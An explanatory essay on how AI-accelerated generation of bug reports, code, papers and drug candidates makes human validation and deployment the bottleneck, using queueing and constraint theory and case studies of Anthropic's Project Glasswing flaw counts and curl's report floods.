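# When AI speeds up production and human validation becomes the bottleneck

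## What a binding constraint is and how it moves

AI systems now find software flaws faster than people can repair them, as Hendrix and Faler described in *Bugmageddon?* (2026). By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had used its own AI models to collect 37,966 suspected flaws in open-source programs, had reported 5,087 to the programs' maintainers, and knew of 629 repairs (Anthropic, 2026).

Once a software flaw is found, someone has to confirm that it is real, someone has to write a repair, and users have to install it. If AI speeds up only the finding, the other steps determine how quickly flaws get fixed. The same can happen with program code, research papers and drug candidates, which AI can now produce much faster than people can check them and put them to use. Factory managers faced this problem long before AI, and much of the vocabulary for it comes from them.

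### Stages, capacity and throughput

A pipeline is the ordered series of stages that a piece of work passes through before it has an effect in the world. Generation produces candidates, such as bug reports, code, papers or molecules. Validation, which many writers call verification, establishes that a candidate is correct, safe and worth using, whether through a person reading it, a trial or a program that runs a fixed test. Deployment puts the validated result into use, as when an administrator installs a patch or a doctor prescribes a drug. Validation and deployment are downstream of generation, meaning they come later in the pipeline.

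Validation and deployment can be separate bottlenecks. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers release a fix, but warns that the fix may not be widely installed.

The capacity of a stage is the most work it can complete per unit of time at a given standard. A reviewer who skims gets through more code in a day, but their capacity hasn't increased, because they are reviewing to a lower standard. Throughput is the amount of finished work that leaves the whole pipeline per unit of time. The binding constraint, or bottleneck, is the stage whose capacity currently limits throughput, so only increasing that stage's capacity raises throughput.

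Economists use the phrase in nearly the same sense. In growth diagnostics, a method for choosing which economic reforms to try first, the most binding constraint is the one whose removal would raise a country's growth the most. Santos and Hani (2021), in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, stress that nobody can identify it by looking at one factor alone. Skills hold a country back only if they are scarcer than the other things firms need alongside them. By 2005 Thailand had only reached Ghana's 2000 level of schooling, yet Thai incomes had boomed while Ghanaian incomes stagnated. Ghana had greatly expanded schooling, but schooling was apparently not the input in short supply.

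### The smallest capacity sets the output

A stage cannot pass on work it has not finished, and it cannot finish work it has not received. So if every unit has to go through every stage, long-run throughput can be no higher than the smallest capacity in the chain:

throughput = min(capacity of stage 1, capacity of stage 2, …, capacity of stage n)

Blackstone (2001), in *Theory of constraints*, a review of the management literature, gives the same rule for a factory line, where the slowest station determines the output. Economists call production of this kind Leontief production: a surplus of one input does nothing to make up for a lack of another. (Models of whole economies often use a softer version, in which it helps a little.)

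Take a pipeline with three stages, and suppose for simplicity that every candidate is sound. The numbers are units per day.

| | Generation capacity | Validation capacity | Deployment capacity | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before AI | 10 | 15 | 40 | 10 |
| With AI | 100 | 15 | 40 | 15 |
| With AI and four times the validators | 100 | 60 | 40 | 40 |

Before AI, generation is the binding constraint. The validators can handle 15 units a day but receive only 10, so they are idle a third of the time. AI then multiplies generation by ten, but output rises only by half, from 10 to 15. Raising generation to 15 would have increased output by the same amount. The other 85 units a day join a backlog, which is work that has arrived at a stage but hasn't been handled yet. In the last row, the organisation quadruples its validators, and output stops at 40 because deployment has become the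 constraint.

In real pipelines, some candidates fail validation and capacities fluctuate. If only half the candidates were sound, the same validators would examine 15 a day and approve seven or eight. *Throughput bottleneck detection in manufacturing* (Skoogh, Thürer and colleagues, 2023) describes how a breakdown at one machine blocks the machines before it and starves the ones after it, so the bottleneck at a given moment may differ from the bottleneck on average. It cites a semiconductor line whose throughput varied between 475 and 800 batches. A line with breakdowns will usually produce somewhat less than the average capacity of its slowest stage.

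The stages can also change. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, start from Leontief production, in which a firm must complete every step in a sequence, and then let the firm choose where people step in. The firm can have AI carry out several consecutive steps and have a worker check only the last result. In their example, a data scientist needs the same effort to check an AI-drafted report whether or not the AI also ran the analysis behind it. But a longer chain of AI steps is less likely to come out right. So a firm can sometimes get more finished work out of the same checking capacity by checking less often, provided that the AI is reliable enough. Small improvements in the AI may change very little until it reaches that level of reliability, when the firm reorganises and gets the gain all at once.

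### Amdahl's law

A second rule comes from computing, and people often run it together with the first. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, was arguing against the hope that many processors working side by side would make computers vastly faster. He observed that about 40% of the instructions that computers executed went on data management "housekeeping", which seemed to allow only one step at a time. A machine built for a single purpose might halve that share, he thought, but would hardly cut it to a third. That leaves somewhere between 13% and 20% of the work that extra processors cannot touch, and he put the ceiling at five to seven times the original speed. His paper contains no equations. The formula that now carries his name came later:

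speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the improved part's share of the original time, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. If the whole job originally took 1 unit of time, the untouched part still takes 1 − p, and the improved part now takes p/s instead of p. The new time is the sum of the two, so the speedup is 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s). It never exceeds 1 / (1 − p), however large s becomes.

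Dubach (2026), in *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*, cites an estimate by the consultancy Bain that writing and testing code takes 25–35% of the work of delivering a program. If writing code takes 30% of delivery time and becomes ten times faster, delivery becomes 1 / (0.7 + 0.03) = 1.37 times faster. If coding were instantaneous, delivery would become 1 / 0.7 = 1.43 times faster, which is about 4% faster than with the tenfold speedup.

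Amdahl's law concerns the time that one job takes from start to finish. The minimum rule concerns how many jobs come out per day when all the stages are working at once, each on a different job. The two can give very different answers for the same team. Suppose a new feature takes ten working days, three of them spent writing code. With coding ten times faster it takes 7.3 days. How many features the team ships in a month depends on who does the work:

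- If each developer carries a feature through every step alone, the hours saved on writing go into the other steps, and output rises 1.37 times as well.
- If separate reviewers were already working flat out, output does not rise at all. Each feature may even take longer than before, because it waits in a longer queue, and Amdahl's formula has no term for waiting.
- If the writers were the constraint and everyone downstream had ten times the capacity they needed, output rises tenfold, though each feature still takes 7.3 days.

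Amdahl's law also assumes that the job stays the same size. Justin Rattner of Intel, in a caption to the 2007 reprint of Amdahl's paper, noted that on larger problems the sequential part can shrink to almost nothing, which makes very large numbers of processors efficient. Outside computing, the limit on speedup can likewise be avoided when one check covers a large product as easily as a small one, but it remains when checking grows along with the product.

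### How relieving one constraint exposes another

The best-known account of moving constraints is the theory of constraints, which the management writer Eliyahu Goldratt developed from the 1980s onward, first for factory scheduling. Blackstone reports that Goldratt used "constraint" to mean whatever currently keeps a system from doing better at its goal, not something that might limit it under other conditions.

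In Blackstone's example, a production line can make 10 widgets an hour, but customers buy only 8, so the constraint is the market and speeding up the line is wasted effort. The company hires another salesperson and demand rises to 12. Now the constraint is inside the factory, at the fourth of six stations, which can process 10 an hour. If the manager keeps matching the pace of the market, 12 widgets an hour will enter the line and half-finished ones will pile up. If the company buys a machine to bring the fourth station up to 12, the second station, which can also process 12, no longer has spare capacity and needs enlarging too.

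Goldratt turned this into a five-step routine, and *A Guide to Implementing the Theory of Constraints (TOC)* reproduces the original 1990 wording. First, managers identify the constraint. Second, they exploit it, which means getting as much out of it as they can without adding capacity. Third, they subordinate everything else to it, so that the other stages run at its pace. Fourth, they elevate it by adding capacity. Fifth, if that removes the constraint, they return to the first step and take care that old habits do not become the next constraint.

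Subordination is the step people find hardest to accept. The first station in Blackstone's factory can make 15 widgets an hour and should stand idle a third of the time, which looks like waste if each station is judged separately. With AI, subordination means running a cheap, fast generator well below full speed. Some maintainers of open-source software have asked for this. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), they wanted flaw reports to arrive more slowly because they needed time to design the repairs.

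### Telling whether a constraint has moved

In a factory one can often find the bottleneck by walking along the line. *Reliable shop floor bottleneck detection for flow lines* gives the rule of thumb that full stores and blocked machines mean the bottleneck is further downstream, while empty stores and machines waiting for work mean it is upstream. Skoogh and colleagues list more formal methods, such as measuring which station has the longest queue or the longest average wait. But Roser, Nakano and Tanaka (2002), in *Shifting Bottleneck Detection*, call the search "no trivial task", partly because the bottleneck may shift from one machine to another while people are looking for it.

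A queue in front of validation shows that validation is the constraint today, but showing that the constraint moved there also takes evidence from before generation sped up. In that earlier period, validators should have had time to spare, and extra candidates should have led to extra output. After generation sped up, output should have risen for a while and then levelled off. The best evidence from after the change comes from enlarging one stage at a time. If the constraint has moved to validation, adding validators will raise output and adding candidates will not.

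Three other situations produce the same complaint, that AI makes a great deal of material and little comes of it.

The AI may not work well enough. If most of its candidates are wrong, or if using it takes as long as doing the job by hand, useful generation has not risen and the later stages have no surge to absorb. Dubach recounts a 2025 trial by the research group METR in which sixteen experienced developers took 19% longer over their tasks with AI tools than without, while believing they had been 20% faster. Review could hardly have been their new bottleneck, since the writing itself had slowed down. (METR's later data put the difference near zero, and METR concluded that the tools probably did help by early 2026.) Santos and Hani describe the same problem in education, where schooling expanded without improving skills. In six of ten developing countries, at least half of the young adults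 who had finished primary school could not read a few sentences unaided. This problem does not apply to the software flaws, since outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they examined for Anthropic.

Slow adoption is another possibility. People may not be using the AI, in which case generation has not sped up, or they may not want what the pipeline produces. The second happened in Blackstone's factory when customers bought 8 widgets an hour. Finished goods piled up at the end of the line while every station had time to spare, whereas a bottleneck at validation makes finished goods scarce. On whether people use the AI, Dubach cites a survey of 121,000 developers in which 92.6% used AI coding tools at least once a month, and six research efforts that put the productivity gain for whole organisations at roughly 10%. Monthly use may be light use, but it is difficult to blame such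 small gains on people refusing to try the tools.

In the third situation, which is the easiest to mistake for a moved constraint, validation may have been the limit all along, and AI has only made the queue long enough to notice. In the three-stage example, suppose that generation had been 20 a day from the start. Output would have been 15 a day both before and after AI, and only the size of the backlog would have changed. Dubach seems to contradict himself on this point. He writes that coding was never the bottleneck in software, and a few lines later that AI tools move the bottleneck downstream, but a bottleneck cannot move out of coding if it was never there. The 10% figure does not settle the question either. Amdahl's formula gives the same 10% if coding is 30% of the work and becomes only about 1.4 times faster. Measurements at each stage are needed because a modest tool and a backed-up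 review stage can produce the same overall gain.

Those measurements look different from one field to the next, because the people who validate, and the standard they work to, are different.

| Field | Generation | Validation | Deployment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security | AI reports suspected flaws | Security firms and maintainers reproduce each flaw | Maintainers release a patch and users install it |
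| Software | AI writes code | Developers review and test the code | The team releases it to users |
| Science | AI drafts papers and proofs | Referees and other experts check them | Other researchers build on the results |
| Medicine | AI proposes molecules | Trials in patients test safety and benefit | Doctors prescribe the approved drug |

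## What happens when more arrives than can be validated

In the three-stage example, AI sent the validators far more than they could handle. But a queue forms even when validators are fast enough on average, and the wait gets long before they reach full capacity.

### How a queue grows

Suppose 5 bug reports reach a team each day, and a report spends 12 days with the team on average. Then the team has about 60 unfinished reports at any time. The rule behind this is Little's law:

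backlog = arrival rate × average time in the system

*A Proof for the Queuing Formula* (Little, 1961) showed that the formula needs very few assumptions. The long-run averages have to settle to fixed values, but it doesn't matter how the arrivals are spaced, how long each check takes or how many people do the checking. *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) gave a simpler proof, using a graph of the number of items in the system over a period that starts and ends with none. Each item adds one to the height of the curve for as long as it waits, so the area under the curve is the total waiting time of all the items. Dividing that area by the length of the period gives the average backlog, and dividing it by the number of items gives the average wait. The average backlog therefore equals the average wait multiplied by the arrival rate, which is the number of items divided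 by the length of the period.

The law is handy because outsiders can often see two of the three quantities. If a project's public list shows 60 open reports and 5 new ones a day, the delay is about 12 days. (If the backlog is still growing, this understates the wait that a new report faces.)

Predicting the wait takes a model of the stage itself. In the simplest one, a single validator, or a team that works as one, receives reports at random moments, and the checks vary randomly in length. Then:

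average time from arrival to finished check = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

With a capacity of 10 reports a day, this gives:

| Arrivals per day | Average time to a finished check | Average backlog |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 9.5 | 2 days | 19 |
| 9.9 | 10 days | 99 |
| 12 | keeps rising | grows by 2 every day |

The formula comes from a balancing argument. Over a long period, the backlog must go from 3 reports to 4 about as often as it goes from 4 to 3. With 8 arrivals a day and a capacity of 10, the validator must therefore spend 0.8 times as much time with 4 reports in hand as with 3, and the same ratio holds between any two neighbouring numbers. The average backlog is then 0.8 / (1 − 0.8) = 4 reports. By Little's law, with 8 reports arriving a day, each takes an average of 4 / 8 = half a day from arrival to the end of validation.

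The check takes a tenth of a day, and the rest is waiting. Reports come in bunches, and a validator who is idle before a bunch arrives can't use those hours to check it. Raising arrivals by 19%, from 8 to 9.5 a day, quadruples the average time from arrival to finished check. Validation doesn't yet limit output at 9.5, because an extra report still leads to an extra finished check, though the people doing the work may well feel that it does. At 12 a day, the backlog keeps growing, so there is no stable average. After 100 days the backlog is 200 reports, and a new one waits 20 days.

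Queues get even longer when the time per check varies. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) compares a team that does its tasks by hand with one that reviews AI drafts. By hand, each task takes about an hour, with little variation. Reviewing a draft takes half an hour, but 15% of drafts contain an error that escapes review and later causes more than two hours of extra work. With AI, the average task therefore takes 0.85 hours. But if tasks arrive at a rate that would keep the manual team busy half the time, the paper's formula gives an average wait of 42 minutes with AI and 33 without, because an occasional long repair delays every task behind it. AI shortens the queue only if the manual team would be busy more than about 76% of the time. At 90%, the wait is about three hours with AI and five without. The parameters are illustrative, but whatever their values, waiting time depends on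 how much tasks vary in length as well as on how long they take on average.

### What one real finding costs

The quality of arrivals matters as much as their number. If every report takes the same time to check, then:

hours per real finding = hours per report / share of reports that are real

If each report takes one hour to check, a validator spends an average of 2 hours per real finding when half the reports are real and 20 hours when 5% are. In a 40-hour week, the validator confirms 20 findings in the first case and 2 in the second, even if the same number of reports arrives in both.

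The formula assumes that rejecting a false report takes as long as confirming a real one, but often it doesn't. If 5% of reports are real and validators can dismiss a false one in ten minutes, each real finding takes one hour plus nineteen dismissals, or a little over four hours. More convincing false reports take longer to dismiss, so fluent, detailed ones push the total time back towards 20 hours.

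Better reports reduce the time spent checking per real flaw, but they may not reduce the total work. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), he reported that the share of security reports confirmed as real had recovered to 15–16%, or one in every six or seven, about where it was before AI. But a month later, Willison (2026) quoted him in *The pressure* as saying that reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate. If each report takes as long to check as it did in 2024, the team spends about as much time checking per real flaw as it did then, but it has four to five times as much checking to do overall and more real flaws to repair.

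### Why cheap generation lets weak submissions through

Before AI, much of the screening happened before submission, because weak reports weren't worth the effort of writing. Suppose a careful report takes eight hours to write, the writer's time is worth $50 an hour, and a real finding earns $1,000. The report costs $400, so it is worth writing only if it has at least a 40% chance of being right. If AI can write it for $1, a 0.1% chance is enough, so even honest, careful writers have a reason to submit reports that are unlikely to be right.

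Good presentation also used to be informative because it took effort. Economists call this costly signalling, an idea Michael Spence developed in the 1970s. A signal is informative when able people can send it more easily than others can. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied this on Freelancer.com, where workers apply for short coding jobs with a written proposal and an asking price. Before language models spread, a proposal one standard deviation better tailored to the job improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as asking $26 less. Tailoring took effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would finish the job. After the models spread, employers put much less value on tailoring, and it no longer predicted success.

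Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same platform's launch of an AI letter-writing tool in April 2023. After the launch, the correlation between tailored letters and callbacks fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, because employers could not tell which letters had been written with it.

How much harm this does is less clear. Galdin and Silbert simulated a market with no written signal. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, yet the total gain to workers and employers fell by only 1%. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, pay or job completion after the tool arrived. In that market, then, the loss of signal affected who was hired much more than how much work was done. The harm may be greater in validation, because accepting a wrong result can be much worse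 than hiring a slightly less able web designer.

### How an overloaded stage can respond

The people who run an overloaded stage can let the backlog grow. This works for a temporary surge, although recovery is slow. If a stage that can handle 10 items a day receives 12 a day for 100 days and then 8 a day, clearing the backlog takes roughly another 100 days. If arrivals stay above capacity, the delay grows without limit, and a finding may be out of date by the time anyone looks at it.

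Sorting by signals that are easy to read puts the most promising items first but adds no capacity. Unless validators favour items that are quick to check, sorting changes who waits but not the average wait. In a permanently overloaded queue, validators never reach the items at the bottom, which are in effect rejected without a decision. The signals can also be unfair or easy to fake. As tailored letters lost their value on Freelancer.com, the correlation between callbacks and workers' reputation scores rose by 22%, which Cui and colleagues warn may favour established workers over newcomers. Self-declaration is even less reliable. According to LWN, a news site covering Linux and open-source software, curl asked people submitting reports to say whether they had used AI, and they stopped admitting to it after three or four reports.

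Rationing controls the backlog by refusing work before it joins the queue. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for limiting how much AI output reaches human reviewers, shows that if demand keeps growing while review capacity stays fixed, the share of work admitted must fall towards zero. If demand starts at 12 items a day and doubles every year, a stage that can handle 10 a day can admit 83% at first and under 3% after five years. Letting submitters bypass the cap by proving their identity doesn't solve this, because someone has to check identities, and a second queue can form there.

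Charging for submissions partly replaces the effort that used to discourage weak ones. In the $1,000 example, a $50 charge raises the chance of success a submitter needs to break even from 0.1% to about 5%. But it also turns away people with good reports and no money, and volunteers who wouldn't have been paid anyway. Charging for a higher submission limit does less to discourage careless submissions. Freelancer.com gave free members 6 bids a month and let those paying $8.95 make 100, and the average job in the sample studied by Cui and colleagues still attracted about 51 bids.

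Of these responses, only hiring increases validation capacity without lowering the standard. When arrivals are close to capacity, even a small increase in capacity helps a great deal. With 9.5 arrivals a day, raising capacity from 10 to 11 a day cuts the average time from two days to two-thirds of a day. However, qualified people may be scarce, and existing validators have to train the new ones, which reduces capacity at first. If arrivals grow by half every year, the staff has to grow at the same rate to keep up.

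Validators can also lower their standard and spend less time on each item. Bartolucci and Vivo argue that it is what a sensible reviewer would do under pressure, since every minute spent on one draft delays all the others. In their model, the reviewer looks closely at a draft only if its estimated chance of containing an error exceeds a threshold:

threshold = cost of a minute's delay to the queue / (effectiveness of review × cost of a missed error)

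A longer queue raises the threshold for careful review, which is how likely a draft must be to contain an error before it gets one. In one example, risky drafts become more common, which adds to the reviewer's work and raises the threshold from about 11% to 33%. A draft with a 25% chance of being wrong would have been reviewed carefully before, but now it goes straight through. Some of the missed errors then come back as rework and lengthen the queue again.

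At its extreme, this becomes the last response, skipping validation. That removes the queue but leaves whoever relies on the result to bear the consequences of any errors. Economists have begun to model when firms would deliberately choose this. Monperrus, a software researcher, thinks overloaded reviewers will drift into it without choosing to, as they burn out, cut corners and finally approve everything. He concludes that AI should do the checking. He offers little measurement of how often reviewers drift this way, but the threshold model would lead one to expect it.

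### When validators can check only a few candidates

A checker with limited capacity can benefit from a larger pool of candidates if a low-effort screen can pick out the better ones. Lei You (2026) calculates the size of this benefit in *Epistemic Throughput*. Monperrus's rule to "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker" may therefore be too strict.

In this model, a group has a fixed period in which to learn as much as possible. It can glance at K candidates and properly check B of them. A fraction p of the candidates are informative, meaning that a proper check would teach the group something, and the rest are a waste of time. The glance gives a rough score. Its quality, J, is the number of bits of information it carries about whether a candidate is informative. The main result is a ceiling on what the group can learn:

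gain ≤ (information per useful check) × B × (p + 0.59 × √(J × K / B))

The part in brackets is a ceiling on the share of checks that find an informative candidate. Choosing at random gives p, and the square root is the most that screening can add. Suppose there are 1,000 candidates, 100 checks and p = 10%, and the glance carries 0.01 bits, about 2% of what a perfect screen would provide. Random choice finds 10 informative candidates, and the ceiling with screening is about 29. With 4,000 candidates and the same 100 checks, the ceiling rises to 47. So even a poor screen could help the same number of checks find many more informative candidates, although quadrupling the pool only doubles the most that screening can add.

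Ranking everything by score and checking the top B achieves the same square-root growth, at least when the screen is weak and the group checks a fixed fraction of the pool. When the group can check only a tiny fraction, the benefit of a larger pool depends on how the scores are distributed. If they follow a bell curve, going from 100 candidates per check to 10,000 increases the benefit of screening by less than half, because the best of a huge pool is only slightly better than the best of a large one. If a few candidates score far above the rest, the same increase can triple the benefit. A group can test this by doubling the pool. If the top few candidates barely improve, generating more won't help much.

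The model covers one period, so no backlog carries over and nobody learns from earlier checks. It treats candidates as independent, gives every check the same cost, and leaves out people who write submissions to fool the screen. The most serious limitation for AI is that the model allows K to grow while J and p stay fixed. On Freelancer.com, the flood of tailored letters made tailoring a poor signal. If K quadruples and J falls to a quarter, the square root doesn't change. If p also falls, the group learns less from the larger pool.

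### When wrong results get through

Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, look at a loop that runs many times. An AI system generates candidates, a checker accepts or rejects them, the accepted ones go into a store, and developers retrain the system on the store. Suppose the checker examines every candidate and repeats are rare. Then, for a given budget per round:

new discoveries ≈ budget / (generation cost + validation cost) × r × m

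Here r is the share of valid new candidates that the checker accepts, and m is the share of all candidates that are both valid and new. If each candidate costs $1 to generate and $99 to validate, a budget of $10,000 a round covers 100 candidates. Making generation free raises that to 101, while halving the cost of validation nearly doubles it. Discovery is validation-limited when, as in this example, cheaper generation hardly increases the output.

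The second result concerns errors. As the loop finds the easy discoveries, m shrinks, but the supply of wrong candidates need not shrink with it. Suppose half of all candidates are wrong, the checker accepts 1% of those by mistake, and it accepts 90% of the valid new ones. The remaining candidates repeat earlier discoveries. For every 10,000 candidates, the store gains:

| Candidates that are valid and new | Valid results added | Wrong results added | Wrong share of additions |
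| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 1,800 | 50 | 3% |
| 1% | 90 | 50 | 36% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 50 | 85% |

The wrong share differs across the three rows even though the checker is equally good in all of them. Avestimehr and colleagues call this the contamination trap. To keep the wrong share to 10% in the middle row, the checker would have to accept only 0.2% of wrong candidates instead of 1%. Retraining can make matters worse, because the system may learn from a wrong result and generate more like it. Tying each new version to a fixed original model limits this effect but leaves the wrong results in the store. The trap does not arise where a proof checker rejects every invalid formal proof. It can arise in work on molecules and materials, because experiments and simulations sometimes give false positives.

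Even with a perfect checker, each new discovery can take more checking than the last. If a few discoveries are easy to find and the rest get rarer following a power law, the number of candidates needed grows faster than the number of discoveries. With an exponent of 2, twice as many discoveries take four times as many candidates, and four times as much checking if someone checks them all. Human experts can help by steering the generator towards unexplored areas. Raising m from 1% to 5% in the example would give five times as many valid results from the same amount of checking and cut the wrong share from 36% to 10%.

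*NOVA* treats discoveries as separate items that are either valid or not, which fits a proof better than a new way of thinking about a problem. It leaves out validation time and correlated errors, as when two checkers with the same blind spot miss the same mistake. Its checker examines every candidate, so the model can't be used to decide which to examine first, which is the problem Lei You addresses. Neither model contains a queue, so neither accounts for reviewers becoming less careful as work piles up. If pressure raised the rate of mistaken acceptances from 1% to 2%, the wrong share in the middle row would rise from 36% to 53%.

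## Software flaws, where confirming and repairing are the slow steps

To confirm a security flaw, someone has to reproduce it, or make it happen again, under controlled conditions. They then report it privately to the program's maintainers, who judge how serious it is, write a patch and release it for users to install. Many flaws also receive a CVE number, an entry in a shared public catalogue, so that people know they are discussing the same flaw.

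The finder usually keeps the details secret in the meantime. Anthropic follows a convention under which the finder publishes them 90 days after discovery or, if a patch comes sooner, about 45 days after the patch. The delay gives maintainers time to write the patch and users time to install it before attackers learn of the flaw. This works if 90 days is long enough for a repair and few other people are likely to find the same flaw in that time, but AI has made both conditions less likely to hold.

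### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to get flaws in important software repaired before attackers had AI good enough to find them. About 50 partner organisations received access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had kept from the public because it was so good at finding flaws. After a month, the partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Anthropic meanwhile used the model to search more than 1,000 open-source programs. Most of the partners' results are private, but Anthropic publishes a dashboard for the open-source work. On 2 November 2026 it showed these totals:

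| Stage | Findings | What the number covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Candidates | 37,966 | Everything Claude flagged, before any check |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Six outside security firms try to reproduce each flaw |
| Confirmed | 6,009 | 94.2% of those reviewed |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 1,862 after review and 3,225 without it |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Maintainers have replied |
| Patched | 629 | Maintainers have released a fix |

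Nearly two-thirds of the reports went to maintainers without the outside review, in some cases because maintainers had asked for everything at once. The 94.2% figure therefore doesn't apply to most reports. It also may not hold for the roughly 28,000 candidates that nobody has reviewed or reported, since Anthropic prioritizes the ones that look most serious.

On 22 May, the dashboard showed 23,019 candidates, 1,596 reports and 97 patches. Over the following 164 days, Anthropic's totals grew by about 91 candidates, 21 reports and 3 patches a day. On 2 November, about 4,460 reported flaws had no patch. At the same rate of patching, maintainers would need nearly four years to repair them, even if no new reports arrived.

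There are several reasons to treat that estimate as rough:

- Many of the reports were only weeks old in November.
- Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic then has to find the patch by searching the code, so it probably misses some.
- Maintainers will decide that some of the flaws aren't worth fixing, and the unreviewed reports may include false ones.
- The counting rules changed. As Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains, the company discovered that many of its reports duplicated others of its own, and it stopped counting them. The total for reports was lower in November than in October as a result. Maintainers actually received more than 21 reports a day.

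Recent reports can't explain all of the shortfall, though. Maintainers already had 1,596 reports on 22 May, and by late August they had had all of them for at least 90 days. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those early reports, about 60% of them (somewhat less without duplicates) would still have lacked a patch in November. Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch, but that average presumably covers only flaws patched by then, a few weeks into the project.

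Software flaws wait for both validation and repair. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), the company had over 29,000 candidate flaws in early October and had reviewed about 6,000. By 2 November it had almost 9,000 more candidates but had completed only a few hundred more reviews. Anthropic calls human review the "rate limiting step", and it clearly limits the number of reviewed reports.

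The evidence suggests that maintainers' limited time is what holds down the number of repaired flaws. Between early September and early November, the number of reported but unfixed flaws on Anthropic's public list rose from 2,096 to 4,866. Patches kept arriving at three or four a day, about the same rate as over the summer. If a shortage of reports had been limiting repairs, more than doubling the backlog should have sped them up. Repairs of the newest reports may still show up later. But Anthropic holds back some confirmed flaws and considers how many reports a project already has when deciding whom to contact, which would make little sense if maintainers had time to spare.

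### How many of the flaws matter

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the company's researcher Patrick Garrity, gives the harshest reading of these numbers. It counts only 217 fixes, not 629, and only 15 of the 217 were new since September. Garrity's figures come from Anthropic's ledger, a public list of the findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Of its 7,349 entries, 1,654 are marked as duplicates and 419 as withdrawn. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) breaks down the rest: 4,866 reported without a recorded fix, 193 not yet reported, and the 217 fixed.

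The gap between the ledger's 217 fixes and the dashboard's 629 is partly due to timing. The ledger hides the details of a finding until its disclosure period ends, and Anthropic updates it in occasional large batches, so a recent patch can count toward the dashboard's total long before the ledger shows which flaw it fixed. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reported a similar gap, with 421 patches on the dashboard and 202 in the ledger. But timing can't explain the whole gap. Most of those 421 patches were more than 45 days old by November, yet the ledger had reached only 217, so it seems to be missing fixes. Garrity's search of public records supports this. He found 442 CVE entries he could attribute to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. The dashboard's 629 is probably closer to the true number, but it is still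 only 12% of the reported flaws.

Garrity also doubts the 94.2%, because the confirmation rate went up while duplicates went from 2 to more than 1,600. He takes the duplicates as a sign that other people found the flaws first, while Anthropic had yet to report them. Anthropic's definitions suggest a simpler explanation, since an entry marked as a duplicate repeats another of Anthropic's own findings and the confirmation rate counts duplicates as real. The rate also counts flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because an attacker could not normally reach the faulty code. So even if the 94.2% is accurate, readers can't tell much from it about how many different flaws are worth a maintainer's time. More than a fifth of the ledger's entries were repeats, and the 37,966 candidates probably include many too.

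His point about severity is harder to answer. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Anthropic's figures from May show the same tendency. Of 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical, outside reviewers confirmed 1,587 as real but only 1,094 as high or critical. A queue sorted by Claude's ratings would therefore put many less serious flaws near the front.

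Neither VulnCheck nor Anthropic is neutral. VulnCheck sells data that helps companies decide which flaws to patch first, so it benefits if customers believe that long lists of flaws mean little without expert ranking. Anthropic sells the models that find the flaws and keeps the only complete count of its own results. They agree on the main point, that flaws are being found far faster than they are repaired. Garrity puts more of the blame on the quality and handling of the findings, while Anthropic blames the shortage of people.

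### What the reports are like for curl

Curl, the data-transfer program described earlier as flooded with reports, shows the same process from the maintainers' side. Its team has changed its rules several times in 2026.

At the end of January, curl stopped paying for bug reports. According to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project had concluded that rewards gave people too much reason to invent problems. The reports later improved, but their volume became the problem. In May, curl's lead developer wrote in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) that Anthropic's model had found one vulnerability. Garrity notes that the model had reported five, of which three were false and one was an ordinary bug. Other people then searched the code, and SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reported that a later release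 fixed 18 flaws, a record for a single curl update. Maintainers rated four of them medium and fourteen low.

By June the curl team wanted a rest. In *curl summer of bliss*, Stenberg (2026) announced that the project would accept no security reports by web form or email from 1 July until 3 August, with an exception for customers with paid support contracts. Afterwards, in *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) described the month as "fine" and called the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while.

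With the form closed, a serious flaw found on 2 July would have waited a month, so Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead security for the programming language Go, at first thought the break went too far. He changed his mind while writing *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (Valsorda, 2026). He argues that maintainers used to owe outside researchers a quick answer because their reports contained knowledge that the maintainers could not easily get elsewhere. Now maintainers can run the same AI themselves. Sorting through a stranger's reports takes about as much work as sorting through the AI's output, so the reports save them little work.

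In autumn 2026, Google also stopped accepting reports about flaws in its products through its open-source reward programme. It said it was receiving more automated submissions and that most were invalid (Martin, 2026, *Google stopped paying for tails*). This is very different from Anthropic's 94.2%, and the difference is probably due to who filters the reports. Anthropic pays firms to reproduce flaws before most of its reviewed reports go out, while a stranger hoping for a reward can send whatever the AI produces.

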